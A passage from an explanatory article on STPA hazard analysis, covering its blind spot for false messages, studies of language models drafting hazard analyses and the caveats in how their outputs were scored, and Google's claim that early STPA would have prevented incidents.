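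The method also covers only information that fails to arrive. In the switching example, an analyst would suppose that the link from the crew to the agent is broken and quickly see that the crew could end up on a live line. The method would not prompt the analyst to consider a false message, such as "isolated" arriving while the line is still live, because the link itself is working.

### Language models as analysts

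STPA divides an analysis into many small, similar steps, which can take people a long time. Mylius suggests that these small steps make it easier to give some of the work to a language model and check the results. Carlucci and colleagues had a model generate about 250 loss scenarios and a separate copy of it group them into about 30 general ones. They checked the output but warn that a model's help can skew which scenarios people consider. Grouping can also hide an unusual and important scenario in a broader category.

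Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tested a tool built for hazard analysis. A language model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and control actions. For each control action, an ordinary program then creates an empty entry for every type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. But if the model omits a controller at the start, the program creates no entries for that controller.

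Five models used the tool to analyse an automatic emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the analyses with four of the models, the number usually changed little for any one model, so a company that ran one model several times could mistake consistent results for a thorough analysis. The longer lists are not necessarily better, because no safety engineers judged how many of their entries were correct, important or distinct.

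The tool can also compare analyses by different models, but the results depend on how it matches items. An early version matched them by label and reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. The next version matched items by shared words, but matching by meaning gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of item. Comparisons of human analysts have the same problem, so any agreement figure needs an explanation of what counted as a match.

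Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. They found hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, instructions that change between runs, and a report that somebody emails before correcting its errors. From these they derived eight rules for running such a tool, in addition to 21 rules about what it should write, such as never inventing a safety standard.

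Tetteh and colleagues next had models analyse the tool and counted how many of the rules appeared in the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight running rules. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it together produced 12 writing rules and three running rules. They conclude that the model's ability is what limits the analysis.

The better models probably did perform better, but the scores are less meaningful than they look because the models had the rules in their instructions and a program scored the answers by searching for keywords. With no rules in its instructions, the weaker pair covered six of the eight running rules instead of three. With a longer description of the same tool, it covered all eight. An earlier experiment suggested that coverage jumped when the instructions were most complete, but the researchers report that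 the result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

The writing rules had a clearer effect in another experiment, which used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analyses, such as ones with invented citations. The rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. A model that avoids invented citations is easier to work with, but it can still miss an important hazard. Tetteh and colleagues say the most important missing evidence is a comparison with human experts, and recommend that a qualified person review every analysis.

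To get that evidence, researchers could give a model the documents from before the fertiliser plant opened and see whether it finds the missing requirement for the valve. They would have to use an accident that the model could not have read about during training.

### Evidence about preventing losses

The most direct claim about prevention comes from Google, which tried STPA on the reliability of its own services. Mylius reports that two engineers worked on the analysis part-time for five months and found defects. Google estimates that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

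If the estimate is right, that is a good result for a small amount of work. But the incidents had already happened, and a defect is easier to recognise as decisive once its consequences are known. The estimate also holds only if somebody would have acted on the findings in time, and nobody did after the audit at Bhopal.

Online services have serious incidents far more often than chemical plants have explosions, so a company like Google could run a controlled trial. It could choose 20 of 40 similar services at random, apply STPA to those, spend the same number of hours reviewing the other 20 in the usual way, and compare the incidents in both groups over the next two years.
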